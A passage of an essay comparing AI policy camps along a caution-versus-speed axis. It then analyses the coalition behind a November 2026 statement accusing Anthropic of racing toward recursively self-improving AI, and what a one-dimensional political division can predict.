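| Open-weight accelerationists (Mistral's statement) | After, if at all | Many, since each business decides | No special rule | The policy, yes; a release, no | No | Anyone with the hardware |
| Closed-lab accelerationists (Ball's post and plan) | No government approval of each model | Many private standard-setters | Narrow | Yes, and Ball fears early rules that are not | No | A few profitable companies |
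| Safety researchers who work with the labs (Anthropic's proposal) | Before, for frontier models | Many evaluators, but one agency can block | Narrow | Mostly, through courts and yearly reviews | No | A few companies under inspection |
| AI ethics researchers (AI Bill of Rights) | Testing before, monitoring after | Many, including affected communities | General | Yes, users can withdraw a system | Only a set of rights | Not a few companies, according to Gebru and Bender |
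| Advocates of a halt (MIRI's treaty) | Before training begins | One international regime | Broad, including some research | Yes, with a year's notice | No, only a delay until it is safe | Nobody may build more capable ones |
| Social conservatives (Boyd's essay) | Proposes none | No position | Proposes no law | Lost skills may be hard to recover | Partly, a life in which people still do formative work | No position |

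The axis sorts the five AI camps better than its critics might expect, since someone who knew only the camps' order could guess many of their positions. From the open-weight accelerationists to the advocates of a halt, each camp wants more checking before release than the last, and its rules generally cover more. Only the advocates of a halt would give the whole decision to one regime.

The order of the camps along the axis does not match their views on who should hold the most capable systems. Two neighboring camps accept a few companies holding them, while the camps on either side object. The question matters a great deal if the owner of the best AI system could use it to take power. Postrel had little need to ask it in 1998, because owning the best version of a product like a doughnut fryer does not give anyone that kind of power.

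How easily each proposal could be reversed does not match the order either. MIRI's treaty scored worst on Postrel's five characteristics, yet a country could leave it after a year, whereas nobody can take back published model weights. Leaving would be somewhat harder than this comparison suggests, because a large inspection agency would have the means and motive to discourage it.

Boyd does not fit on the axis. He has the clearest picture of a good life but asks for the least law, so his position on regulation reveals very little of what he cares about.

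### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) but "races to build it first". They also accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for "self-serving regulation" and using its reputation for safety to court investors. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

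The signatories included the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the e/acc movement under the name Beff Jezos, also signed, as did Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Torres and Rumman Chowdhury, from the ethics side, signed as well, and so did Joe Allen, a writer long associated with Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme.

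On an axis from caution to speed, Soares and Verdon would be at opposite ends. They jointly opposed a company somewhere between them that builds frontier models quickly and also asks the government to vet them. A simple explanation, based on the table's last column, is that none of their camps wants a few companies to hold the most capable systems. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, similarly told Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, that the signatories disagree on almost everything but all see a threat in any company that equates its own supremacy with everyone's benefit.

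Verdon and the Future of Life Institute still disagree about what should happen next. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, reports that Verdon fears Anthropic will use regulation to lock others into safety requirements. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic would not back a Californian safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI and to push for laws that make its competitors stop as well. If Anthropic agreed, the result would be the regulation Verdon fears. Both men could endorse a complaint about self-serving regulation because it is compatible with thinking there is too much regulation or too little.

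Dellinger is a little unfair to call the wording so vague that almost anyone could accept it. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models and believes Anthropic seeks power, declined to sign because he found the statement too strong. Hendrycks said that many safety groups privately agreed with it but could not sign without risking relationships or future funding. If he is right, the missing names are weaker evidence of what researchers close to the laboratories think than the table's explanation suggests.

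Much of the evidence for the first charge is public. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic's filing for investors describes Claude writing over 90 per cent of its own code, and that the company dropped its promise to pause unsafe development. In a passage that Frazier quotes, Anthropic answers that powerful AI may be coming regardless and that, if so, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier". On that view, a company can consistently warn about a danger and work at the frontier. But the argument works only if the company's influence on safety outweighs the pressure it puts on its rivals. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an extra team usually makes the others take less care.

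The heads of AI companies are also hard to place because their positions have changed. The October 2025 statement calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence had the support of a few staff at the leading American laboratories. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but nobody from their leadership. The chief executive of z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, did sign. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by September 2026 chief executives of frontier companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. A coordinated slowdown is less demanding than a ban, and they can call for one while their own companies keep going. A chief executive's position on caution is therefore a poor guide to what the company will do.

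One statement is a weak test of any theory, because who signs depends largely on what the statement opposes. If the Center for AI Safety had instead asked for signatures against open-weight models, Verdon and Wolf would almost certainly have refused, and some of the researchers who work with the laboratories might have signed. The signatures would then have matched the conventional division between caution and speed much more closely.

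### What a rough division is good for

Political scientists often find that a single dimension predicts votes well but describes opinions badly. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that one left-right dimension correctly classifies more than 80 per cent of the individual votes in the history of the US Congress. Members of Congress have many opinions that this dimension doesn't capture, but a vote on a bill is yes or no, and their parties press them to vote together.

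A bill on AI forces the same kind of choice. Suppose a legislature votes on whether to require testing before frontier models are released. Ethics researchers want the bill to cover more systems, advocates of a halt think it is far too weak, and researchers close to the labs like it as it is. All three groups would probably prefer it to nothing, while both kinds of accelerationist would probably oppose it. In this case the axis predicts the coalition well, and it might be all a lobbyist needs to count votes.

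Public arguments often divide along the same line. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction, and there was a sudden backlash against people who warn about AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted the backlash because they want AI left unregulated. Tyler Johnston is not a neutral witness, since he runs a group that campaigns on AI and later signed the statement against Anthropic. He admits that well-funded groups are also spreading the message about AI risk. But the quarrel he describes is still the familiar one between people who want restraint and people who want to be left alone. Only two months later, Soares and Verdon signed the same statement.

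Governments also use this division, which helps it persist. The host of the interview with Nelson had joined a Canadian task force on AI strategy and found that only four of its thirty members focused on safety, while the others were there to discuss growth. An official who sorts experts this way may never ask whether a safety measure would protect growth, or whether two safety experts disagree about who should be in charge.

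Even if Postrel's scheme doesn't predict alliances, it can make people notice their own habits. Toner used it to criticise her own side's liking for plans that end with a single project in control. Anyone can ask how people would find out that a policy was wrong, and whether they could still change it. Those questions are equally awkward for MIRI, whose treaty would ban some of the research that might show a halt to be unnecessary, and for an accelerationist who would publish the weights of a dangerous model.

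These uses have limits. A legislator who hears that a group is "pro-safety" can reasonably guess that it supports testing, but she still has to ask whether it would let a company publish the weights of a model that passed the tests.
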